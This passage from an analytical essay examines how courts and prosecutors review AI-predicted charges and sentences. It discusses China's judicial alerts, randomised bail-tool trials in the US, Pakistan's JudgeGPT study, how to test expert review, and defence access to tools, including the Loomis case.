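How freely a judge can depart from a prediction depends a good deal on who is alerted when they do. The Diplomat traces China's use of such alerts to judicial reforms of 2014 to 2017. Until then, superiors had to approve a judge's decision before the court issued it. The Supreme People's Court ended that requirement because it invited improper interference, but worried that judges without supervision would apply different standards. Some courts therefore developed an "abnormal judgment warning", used mainly for criminal sentences, that went automatically to the judge's superiors.

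Luo reports, from fieldwork and document analysis, that courts require a search for similar cases before a ruling, and that the courts' internal authorities often define what counts as similar. The system then flags a draft that diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a "correction". The judge must justify the departure to the court's leaders before going ahead. Luo concludes that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning, and reports that judges start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it.

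Fan Chuanming (2024), a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains why the pressure affects judges even if nobody intervenes. Supervisors can see each case, the stage it has reached and how far the judge has departed from the preset standard, but judges cannot tell when supervisors are looking. Appraisals based largely on measurable results affect a judge's rank and bonus. A judge who wants to do well in them has a strong reason to use less discretion and stay close to the standard, which also saves time.

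Supervisors also have good reasons to want these warnings. A judge who gives a friend's son a suspended sentence for robbery should have to explain it to somebody. Warnings limited to large departures could leave judges freer in ordinary cases than the older system did, when a superior could interfere in any judgment. But the people who receive the warnings also influence the judge's career. A judge in the shop case who is confident that five months is right may still impose two months more to avoid an awkward conversation with the head of the division.

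A court could instead send the alert only to the judge and keep a record for the appeal court. The judge could still consult colleagues. Managers could receive totals, such as the number of alerts for each offence, without judges' names. If a court has reason to suspect corruption, it can investigate the case without reporting every departure to superiors.

### Explaining departures, and explaining agreement

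Many courts would probably find it natural to ask for reasons only when a judge departs from the prediction. An unusual sentence needs more explanation than a usual one, and this rule limits paperwork. In the alert example, judges would write 135 explanations per 1,000 sentences.

The drawback is that the rule makes departing from the prediction more work than accepting it. In the shop case, a judge who gives five months has to write an explanation and perhaps defend it in a meeting, while a judge who accepts seven months has to do neither, even though no calculation supports that figure. Over many cases, busy judges will depart less often than they should. For this reason, Wang Yijue argues against setting too many conditions on departures, since predictions are meant to be advisory.

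If judges must explain agreement as well as departure, departing no longer takes more work than agreeing. A judge who accepts the predicted seven months must state what justifies it, and may find that nothing does. In the experiments on reason writing, judges who wrote their reasons before deciding were less influenced by irrelevant feelings, which suggests a further benefit if the reasons are written before the decision. A judge who accepts a figure and then writes a paragraph defending it is closer to the judges who delegated their reasons.

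One objection is that judges would have to write 1,000 explanations instead of 135, and would soon write "the prediction is consistent with the facts of the case" in most of them. A language model could produce that sentence, or a much longer one, without anyone checking the prediction.

The two duties take almost the same amount of work if the judge decides first. The judge records the starting point, baseline and reductions before seeing the prediction, and these explain the sentence whether or not it matches the prediction. The judge then adds a line only if the first figure changes. Similarly, a prosecutor who reviews a predicted charge could write a short note of the evidence for each element of the offence before seeing the prediction. A court that insists on showing the prediction first could ask for a full explanation of agreement in a random sample of cases, chosen after the decision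 so that nobody knows in advance which ones will need it.

On balance, requiring judges to explain only their departures from the prediction seems the worst of these arrangements for a court that wants real review. It demands the most from judges who disagree with the software and leaves no record of how the others reached their decisions.

### What 744 cases a year leave for review

All of this takes time, and the courts with the most advanced software may have the least to spare. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the provincial average. The city's intermediate court credits the increase to an AI system that now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, and says that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt it.

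If a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year and closes 744 cases, each case gets about 2 hours 41 minutes. With the previous year's 495 cases, each got about 4 hours 2 minutes, or 81 minutes more. That time has to cover reading the file, the hearing, any discussion with colleagues and the judgment. These estimates are rough, because assistants do some of the work and a contested fraud takes far longer than an admitted theft. The increase in cases closed may also have causes other than the software, such as longer hours or simpler cases. The case counts don't show how much of the 81 minutes had been spent typing and how much thinking.

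The next table estimates how much time each order of work would take if all 744 cases involved a sentence. It assumes that a judge needs 15 minutes to calculate a sentence independently, 5 minutes to compare it with a prediction, and 20 minutes to deal with an alert. Alerts appear in 13.5% of cases, as in the example above, or about 100 a year.

| Order of work | Judge's time per year |
|---|---|
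| Prediction first, with a one-minute look | 12 hours |
| Prediction first, with an independent calculation and a comparison | 248 hours |
| Expert first, then a comparison | 248 hours |
| Judge's own calculation, then alerts after drafting | 219 hours |

The minutes are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Properly checking a predicted sentence includes the same calculation the judge would make without the tool, so seeing the prediction first saves a lot of time only when the judge skips that calculation. A judge who will do the calculation anyway may as well do it before seeing the prediction, since seeing the prediction first would save no time and would risk anchoring.

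A review of 20 minutes per case would take up about a quarter of the 81 minutes saved. Courts that save time with software therefore have time to check its predictions, as long as they do not use all the saved time for extra cases. A court adopting such a system should include review time when it sets its judges' caseloads, and count a case as finished only when the judge has recorded their own figure.

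## Measuring whether expert review improves decisions

A court can also use the figures judges record before seeing a prediction to check whether their review improves decisions. Fairness ratings and acceptance rates are easier to collect but unreliable. People in experiments rated decisions as fair even when the judge's review was minimal, and judges may have accepted more of the recommendations made with Shanghai's 206 system simply because it predicts what judges usually do.

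### Accuracy, comparison and effect

The three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask about risk assessment tools apply equally to a tool that predicts charges:

1. How often does the tool predict the right charge?
2. Does it do so more often than a prosecutor working alone?
3. Do prosecutors choose better charges with the tool than without it?

Whether a tool is accurate, whether it does better than prosecutors and whether it helps them make better decisions are separate questions. A fairly accurate tool can still do worse than prosecutors, and even one that does better may not help them if they ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the three questions to the stages of drug testing, in which researchers establish basic safety, then compare the drug with a placebo or the current treatment, and finally measure its effect on patients. By that standard,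 a tool supported only by a CAIL2018 score has not passed the first stage.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' bail decisions rather than defendants' behaviour. In simulations, the model reduced crime more than the judges it imitated. It probably did so because it learned what the judges' decisions had in common and not the distractions that affected individual cases. A model that predicts sentences might improve on individual judges in the same way, though no outcome independent of judges' decisions could confirm this.

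### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The best evidence on the third question comes from trials of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation on bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see an automated recommendation. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written materials without a hearing.

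| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Decision matched the recommendation, judge could not see it | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Decision matched the recommendation, judge could see it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Cash bail, judge could not see the recommendation | 25.2% | 81.7% |
| Cash bail, judge could see the recommendation | 25.6% | 76.4% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in Dane County followed the recommendations about 70% of the time. But judges who could not see the recommendation made the same decision in 69.9% of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. In Utah, agreement started much lower but rose by a similar amount. So if a prosecutors' office reports that its staff accept 75% of predicted charges, that figure alone does not show that the predictions influence anyone.

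The trials also had to establish whether the decisions improved. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have done neither if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second error directly, because the defendant was not released on those terms.

If researchers randomly choose which cases come with a recommendation, they can estimate how it changes the number of harmless defendants required to post cash, without knowing the total in either group. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without the recommendation and 1,000 with it. They give signature bonds to 600 people who go on to cause no trouble in the first group and 580 in the second. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of harmless defendants, so judges who saw the recommendation must have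 demanded cash from about 20 more of them.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. The analysis covered only about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the full results could differ.

The tool's performance helps explain this. If judges had followed every recommendation, they would have demanded cash unnecessarily more often than they did. The tool was harsher than the judges and no better at spotting risk, so it was unlikely to improve their decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that showing the recommendation would help most in a small group of cases with high scores on all three risks. Showing it only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

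In Utah, by contrast, the judges were much harsher than the tool, and they demanded cash less often when they saw its recommendation. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues repeated their analysis with many different weights for these harms. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the recommendation, but with other weights the answer was unclear or reversed. More data would not settle which weights to use. Similarly, a prosecutors' office that tests a charge predictor should decide how bad it is to charge a thief with robbery, compared with charging a robber with theft, before it sees any results.

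The same scores had almost no effect on the use of cash bail in Wisconsin but reduced it in Utah. A tool's effect depends on what judges did before they had it, so a result from one court is a poor guide to another, especially in a different country.

### Who benefited from overrides in Virginia

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just above and just below a cutoff in the scores. The guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for those below it. The two groups should be almost identical otherwise, so a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated,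 and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended one.

Judges paid some attention to the scores. People with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones, which left the total use of prison and jail unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the version they published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

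Young defendants benefited most from the overrides. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A court that evaluates these overrides only by whether they prevent reoffending would count them as mistakes, even though they may be correct in law if a young offender is less to blame.

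Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores.

Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. This slightly eases the concern that automation bias grows with familiarity, but it also suggests that judges did not find the scores useful. A trial of only a few weeks would not have shown the decline.

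A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions is more favourable to the tool. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative punishment and the judge agreed, compared with about 26% when the judge chose incarceration. The lead author, Yi-Jen Ho, concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. The comparison cannot establish this, because judges may have incarcerated the people who seemed most likely to reoffend. If so, the judges had noticed a risk that the tool missed. Ho also found that judges rejected recommended alternatives more often for black defendants, which fits the earlier finding on race.

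A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. In a study of bail in Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the tool recommended it. A predicted sentence could similarly protect a judge who fears criticism for being too lenient or too harsh.

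### Judges whose overrides beat the algorithm

Average results can hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined what happened when bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, which allowed a fair comparison. For 90% of the judges, the overrides were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

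Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave. The successful judges seem to have been better at choosing which extra facts to act on.

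The study included only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. Some judges in any group of 62 will do well by luck, so a court that wants to learn from its best reviewers should check that they also do well on a second set of cases. The finding still counts against a common defence of human review, that a judge knows things the tool does not, because the judges who did worse than the algorithm also had extra information and it did not help them.

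### Why an override rate says little

Many courts will find it easiest to count overrides. But the same override rate can come from very good reviewing or very bad reviewing. Suppose a tool predicts the charge in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Experts override 150 predictions. They correct 60 errors, but they also replace 90 correct predictions with wrong charges. That leaves

100 − 60 + 90 = 130 errors

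so the court would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every prediction. The next table compares this result with two other groups of experts who also override 150 predictions.

| Experts | Errors corrected | Correct predictions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at choosing what to override | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| The example above | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Overriding at random | 15 | 135 | 220 |

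The experts in the example are far from careless. They catch 60% of the tool's errors and spoil only 10% of its correct predictions. They still do more harm than good because correct predictions outnumber errors by nine to one. In general, if the tool makes e errors in 1,000 cases, and experts catch a share h of them and spoil a share s of the correct predictions, then

errors left = e(1 − h) + (1,000 − e)s

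If reviewers correct 60% of the tool's errors but change 10% of its correct predictions to wrong ones, review reduces the number of errors only if the tool makes more than about 143 in 1,000 cases. Review would lower 300 errors to 190 but raise 20 errors to 106. A review process that helps with an inaccurate tool can therefore add errors when the tool is more accurate, so a court that buys a more accurate tool should test its review process again.

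A court can have reason to keep expert review even when the tool alone makes fewer errors. Suppose the same experts would make 180 errors without the tool and 130 with it, while the tool alone would make 100. Where the law requires a person to decide, the choice is between 130 and 180 errors, so the tool helps. Better reviewing could prevent the 30 additional errors that experts make compared with the tool alone.

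The errors may also differ in seriousness. If the 60 corrected errors were robbery charges against people who had committed theft, and the 90 new errors were mix-ups between two offences with the same penalty, the review might well be worthwhile.

To calculate any of this, the court has to check accepted predictions as well as overrides. In the example, 90 of the 130 remaining errors are among the 150 overrides, but an audit of overrides alone would miss the other 40, which are among the 850 predictions that experts accepted.

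### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest trial of AI in courts tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot assistant rather than a prediction tool. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
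| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical exercises, including how to check the tool's answers against legal sources. Judges who took it logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than the control group. Judges who had access but only general training logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts than the control group. The targeted course also led judges to use JudgeGPT more to improve and summarise text, and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce invented answers.

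Mehmood and colleagues also report a 6.3% rise in resolved cases, which they estimated by comparing districts rather than the three groups. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, and the data ended in December 2024, before the control group had started its course. The researchers tested whether resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts where a larger share of judges had been assigned to the first targeted course, in March of that year. They allowed for lasting differences between districts and for nationwide changes. In the median district, about 20% of judges were in this group, and the estimated effect was 1,848 extra cases on an average of about 29,200.

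This estimate needs more caution than the results on usage. Judges volunteered for the programme, so a district's share of trained judges may depend on how many wanted to join as well as on chance. The results also cover only one year after the training. The effect seems too large for the amount of use. If the trained fifth of judges accounted for the whole increase, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases. But judges with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, a period in which an average judge in the trial would decide about 1,000 cases.

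The results on training are the most useful for prediction tools. A short practical course changed how judges used the software, while general lectures on technology had much less effect. A court could use a similar course to teach prosecutors to check each element of an offence before they accept a charge. More frequent use of the tool would be a poor measure of that course's success, because a prosecutor who opens every prediction may still accept the wrong ones. The rise in resolved cases cannot be applied to prediction tools, because it does not measure whether judges make better decisions when they see a predicted charge or sentence.

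A general assistant can also become a prediction tool without anyone planning it. In about a fifth of the prompts to JudgeGPT, users asked it to do substantial parts of the judge's job, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little guidance. A court that has approved a chatbot only for research and drafting should check the chatbot's logs for requests like these.

### Why appeals are a weak measure of quality

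Mehmood and colleagues used appeals to check whether faster work had led to worse decisions. The number of appeals to other district court judges per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise and may have fallen slightly. The researchers could not yet see how many decisions higher courts had reversed, because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

An appeal rate shows how often the losing side challenges a decision, which depends on much more than whether the decision is right. In the shop case, suppose a prosecutor accepts a predicted charge of theft although the push made it robbery. The defendant has no reason to appeal against a mistake in his favour. If the judge instead copies a predicted sentence of seven months when five would have been right, the defendant may have served it before an appeal court hears the case. A defendant who has accepted a proposed punishment may also be reluctant to challenge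 it, and one without a good lawyer may not realise the decision is wrong.

Prediction tools could reduce appeals without improving decisions. If lawyers know that a sentence matches the forecast, they may expect the appeal court to uphold it and advise against an appeal. Reversals are better evidence than the number of appeals, because another court has examined the decision, but they cover only appealed cases. Appeal judges who consult the same tool may also repeat its mistakes.

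The researchers also measured the quality of judges' writing by having a language model compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the trial. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Because a model may be biased towards text that another model helped to write, the researchers asked two Pakistani lawyers to compare a sample of the opinions without knowing which was which. The lawyers' combined assessment matched the model's 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% agreement between the two lawyers. The measure is therefore reasonable for writing quality, but a well-written opinion can apply the wrong article of law.

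### A test that a court could run

None of these studies shows whether expert review of predicted charges and sentences improves decisions, so a court that introduces it should run its own test. It is safest to start with mock files made from closed cases, containing only documents that predate the decision. The example here uses a prosecutors' office, but a court could test judges on sentences in the same way.

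The office needs a benchmark of right answers to compare decisions with. At least three experienced lawyers should decide each file separately, without seeing the prediction or the original outcome, and then discuss any differences. The two Pakistani lawyers disagreed in more than a quarter of comparisons, so one expert's opinion is not enough. If the panel cannot agree on a charge, the office should report that file separately and not count either answer as an error. For sentences, the panel should give a range. If its members calculate four, five and six months for the shop theft, a seven-month sentence is one month outside the range. A panel can't detect mistakes that the whole profession makes, such as a customary sentence that is too harsh, but using one is better than treating the original judgment as correct.

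**Planted errors.** Most of the predictions in the mock files should be right, but the organisers should make some of them wrong on purpose. The wrong ones should include the mistakes that matter most in practice:

- a repealed article
- theft in place of robbery because the summary left out a push
- a missing second offence
- a sentence below the legal minimum

Participants should know that some predictions may be wrong, but not which or how many. The office can then measure the share of errors that participants catch and the share of correct predictions they change to wrong ones, and use the formula above to estimate the effect at the tool's real error rate. The estimate will probably be optimistic, because people who encounter many errors in a test become more watchful than they would be at work.

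There is some evidence that people can catch a tool's errors in real work. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about child abuse using a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases.

**Random display.** For each participant, the organisers should divide the files at random into three sets:

| Set | What the participant does |
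|---|---|
| No prediction | Decides, then reconsiders |
| Prediction second | Decides, sees the prediction, then reconsiders |
| Prediction first | Sees the prediction, then decides |

In the first two sets, participants record a decision before they see anything from the tool. Reconsidering may improve a decision even without a prediction, so the first set must also include a second look. Any difference between the final decisions in these two sets then comes from the prediction. Comparing the second and third sets shows how much the order of work matters. If participants adopt many more planted errors when the prediction comes first, the office has direct evidence of anchoring or automation bias among its own staff.

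**Enough decisions.** Predictions change only a minority of decisions, so their effect on errors will be small and hard to detect. In a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, people changed their answers in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs roughly

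n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions. To detect a fall from 13% to 10%, this gives about 1,770 in each set. For a fall from 20% to 10%, about 200 would be enough.

An office can reach the larger number with mock files because many people can decide the same file. If 90 prosecutors each decide 60 files, 20 in each set, the office gets 1,800 decisions per set, while the panel has to decide only 60 files. At half an hour per file, each prosecutor would need 30 hours, so several offices might share the work. Decisions on the same file tend to resemble each other, so the margin of error is larger than the formula gives, and a statistician should allow for this.

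The office should report results separately for common and rare charges, for cases with several defendants, and for errors in each direction, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If participants catch 45 of 50 predictions that are too severe but only 10 of 50 that are too lenient, the average of 55% hides how often they miss the lenient ones. To test for the kind of difference that appeared in Virginia, the office can prepare two versions of some files that differ only in the defendant's sex, ethnicity or home province, and give them to different participants. Each comparison needs enough decisions of its own, which for a rare charge may be possible only with mock files.

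**Live cases.** Mock files cannot show how people behave when they are tired, short of time or worried about blame. After the first stage, the office can randomly select the live cases in which staff see a prediction, as the American trials did. It must not plant errors in these cases, because a real defendant could suffer. The panel should examine a random sample of overridden and accepted predictions, along with cases in which nobody saw a prediction. A prosecutor who sees predictions in half of their cases may learn what the tool tends to predict and apply that to the rest, which would make the effect look smaller. Randomly assigning whole teams avoids this but requires many more participants.

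Before the test begins, the office should write down what counts as an error, how much weight each kind carries and what result would lead it to withdraw the tool. It should also promise not to use the results in staff appraisals, or participants may choose whatever answer looks safest. The live stage should last long enough to show whether people review less carefully, or stop using the tool, after the first few months. When the supplier changes the model or the legislature amends an important article, the office should repeat the test on at least the mock files that the change affects.

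## Telling the defence, hearing challenges and assigning responsibility for errors

Even careful review misses some wrong predictions, and a defendant can then face the wrong charge or sentence. The defendant needs a way to discover the mistake, and someone must be responsible for correcting it.

### One wrong charge, from the tool to the appeal

Suppose that in the shop case the guard has only a bruise. The man pulled his arm free, and the guard lost his balance. Theft is probably the right charge, since the man used only slight force. But the software that summarises the file writes that the man "used violence to escape", and the prediction tool returns robbery. The prosecutor accepts the charge and shows the man a forecast of four years. He admits guilt in return for a recommendation of 36 months, which the judge adopts. The earlier calculation for theft gave five months, so the error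 adds 31 months to his prison sentence.

| Stage | Who could have known | What would have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer | Telling buyers that the tool often mistakes slight force for robbery |
| Purchase | The managers who chose the tool | A trial on the office's own closed theft files |
| Charge | The prosecutor | Reading the medical report and watching the footage |
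| Plea | The defence lawyer, if told about the tool | Comparing the summary with the evidence |
| Judgment | The judge | Checking the evidence for violence |
| Appeal | The appeal judges, if anyone appeals | A record of the summary and the prediction |

Under China's 2022 Opinions, the person who made a judgment is responsible for it, so the judge is formally responsible for the error. The judge could have stopped it, because the duty to adopt a recommended sentence in plea cases does not apply when the judge finds that the facts amount to a different offence. By then, however, the charge, the forecast and the defendant's admission all agreed.

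The developer knows the tool's weaknesses best but knows nothing about the guard's bruise. The judge can find out about the bruise but may know little about the tool. The defence lawyer has the strongest motive to look for the mistake and can ask the client what happened at the door, but may not know that software was involved.

### What the defence needs to challenge a prediction

The defence lawyer first needs notice, before the plea, that someone used a prediction tool and for which decision. If the man in the shop case learns about the forecast only from the judgment, he will already have accepted a punishment based on it.

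The lawyer also needs the exact text or list of facts that the tool processed. Here the lawyer could compare the words "used violence to escape" with a medical report that describes a bruise. This text is probably the easiest and most useful thing to disclose, and a judge can follow a challenge based on it without statistics.

The defence lawyer should receive the tool's complete output. If the tool gave robbery a score of 0.51 and theft 0.47, a lawyer told only "robbery" would not know that the two were nearly tied. For a sentence prediction, the lawyer needs the predicted baseline and adjustments, if the tool produces them, and should know whether the prediction assumes a guilty plea.

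Error rates help only if they cover the kind of prediction in dispute. Suppose a tool names the right charge in 95% of all cases. It predicts robbery in 200 cases with no injury worse than a bruise, and experts later classify 60 of them as theft. The supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but 30% of these robbery predictions are wrong.

Finally, the lawyer needs a way to run the tool. The lawyer could replace "used violence to escape" with "pulled his arm free" and leave everything else unchanged. If the prediction switches to theft, the lawyer has shown, without seeing any code, that it depended on a phrase the summarising software wrote. The test has to use the same version of the tool, and has to be run several times if the tool is a language model. The court still has to decide whether the push was violence in law.

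The defence has more reason to be told about a tool that predicts a sentence than about one that only suggests an article. A prosecutor could object that a tool's output isn't evidence, that judges don't tell the defence which textbook or colleague they consulted, and that the defendant can still contest a robbery charge on the facts and the law. This objection has some force for a suggested article, because the defence lawyer can read the same article. It is much weaker if a forecast has led the judge to impose six months instead of five, because the judgment contains no argument about the forecast for the lawyer to attack. The lawyer also can't consult the tool, as they could a textbook, if only the prosecution and the court may use it.

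### Defence access to Shanghai's 206 system

Wu and Lin write on the University of Cologne's research blog that defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system, cannot challenge its algorithms, and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. They add that the companies behind such systems claim trade secrets, and that public money pays for prosecutors' tools.

A supplier has reason to protect the model's internal numbers and its training data, because a competitor that obtained either could sell a similar product without paying to develop it. But very little of what the defence needs would reveal them. A notice discloses nothing about the design, the inputs come from the defendant's own case, and the output concerns the defendant. Disclosing error rates may embarrass the supplier, but a responsible buyer would already have asked for them.

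Letting the defence run the tool carries a more genuine risk, because someone could submit thousands of invented cases and train an imitation on the answers. A court can deal with this by providing a supervised terminal and limiting runs, perhaps to fifty per case. If the tool also displays past cases, the court may have to remove personal details first.

Wu and Lin recommend giving the defence access to the tools. Access alone would not make the two sides equal, because a legal aid lawyer with an hour for the whole case is unlikely to run even five variations. The court should therefore send the inputs, the output and the relevant error rates with the notice, without waiting for a request.

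### Loomis and the secret risk score

The best-known ruling on a secret algorithm in sentencing concerns a risk assessment of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report also warned that such scores were not meant to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge nevertheless mentioned the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. The sentences totalled six years in prison and five years of supervision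 after release.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its method secret, so he could not check the score.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS compares a defendant with groups of other people.
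- The assessment took his sex into account.

Loomis challenged the secrecy of COMPAS by relying on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the trial judge imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed at least some of the inputs, in the form of 21 questions and answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him. He could verify these and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. But he had no error rates for Wisconsin, because nobody had yet validated COMPAS on the state's population, and he did not know how the software weighed his answers.

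The court also rejected the other two arguments. It held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex in choosing the sentence. A score based on groups could contribute to an individual sentence as long as it did not determine it. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The court also required every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS assessment to carry written warnings:

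- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The comparison uses a national sample without validation for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
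- COMPAS was developed for corrections staff, for decisions such as treatment and parole, rather than for sentencing.

The justices upheld Loomis's sentence, accepting the sentencing judge's later statement that it would have been exactly the same without the score.

### Why the warnings may not help

*Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the ruling failed to protect due process. A common criticism is that the warnings don't help judges weigh a score. A judge who sees a risk of 8 out of 10 and reads that some studies have raised questions doesn't learn whether to treat the 8 as a 7, a 4 or worthless. A more useful warning would state how many people with that score reoffended in Wisconsin and how the figure differed between groups. Judges are also likely to stop reading a warning that is worded the same way in every report.

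The warnings still have some value, because a defence lawyer can quote them to a judge who relies too heavily on the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also wanted them kept up to date, so that the results of any future validation study could replace the statement that no such study exists.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson gave a stronger reason for doubt in her concurring opinion, writing that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but received few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. If the state's highest court could not find out how the tool worked, a trial judge is unlikely to do so from a few lines of warnings. Abrahamson would have required judges to set out the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

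The judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same without the score is also weak evidence. At the sentencing hearing, the judge cited the assessment as one reason for refusing probation. The other reasons may have been enough, but the score could have anchored the judge's decision without the judge noticing. A sentence recorded before the judge saw the score would have shown whether the score changed it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack's concurrence, which allows judges to "consider" COMPAS but not to "rely" on it, has the same problem, because nobody can observe the difference between the two.

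*Loomis* is hard to apply directly to a sentence predictor. It bars courts from using risk scores to determine the severity of a sentence, which is what a sentence predictor forecasts. Risk scores can still inform other decisions, such as the conditions of probation, but extending the ban to sentence predictors would leave them with almost no permitted use. The requirement for independent reasons is easier to apply. In the shop case, the judge would have to justify the number of months without mentioning the forecast.

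The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. The same year, a Kansas appeals court ruled in *State v. Walls* that a defendant was entitled to see the complete risk assessment behind his probation conditions. The trial judge had let him see only a summary. The courts did not order the disclosure of an algorithm in either case. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) traces American courts' caution about AI partly to these early experiences with risk assessment.

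### The right to an explanation in EU law

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). A reasoned judgment should already cover the main elements, so a defendant would gain an account of what the tool predicted and how the judge used it.

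The right has several gaps. It covers only decisions taken "on the basis of" an output, so a judge could reply that the sentence was based on the evidence and the forecast merely confirmed it. A charge predictor in a prosecutor's office may not be on the high-risk list. EU or national law can also make exceptions.

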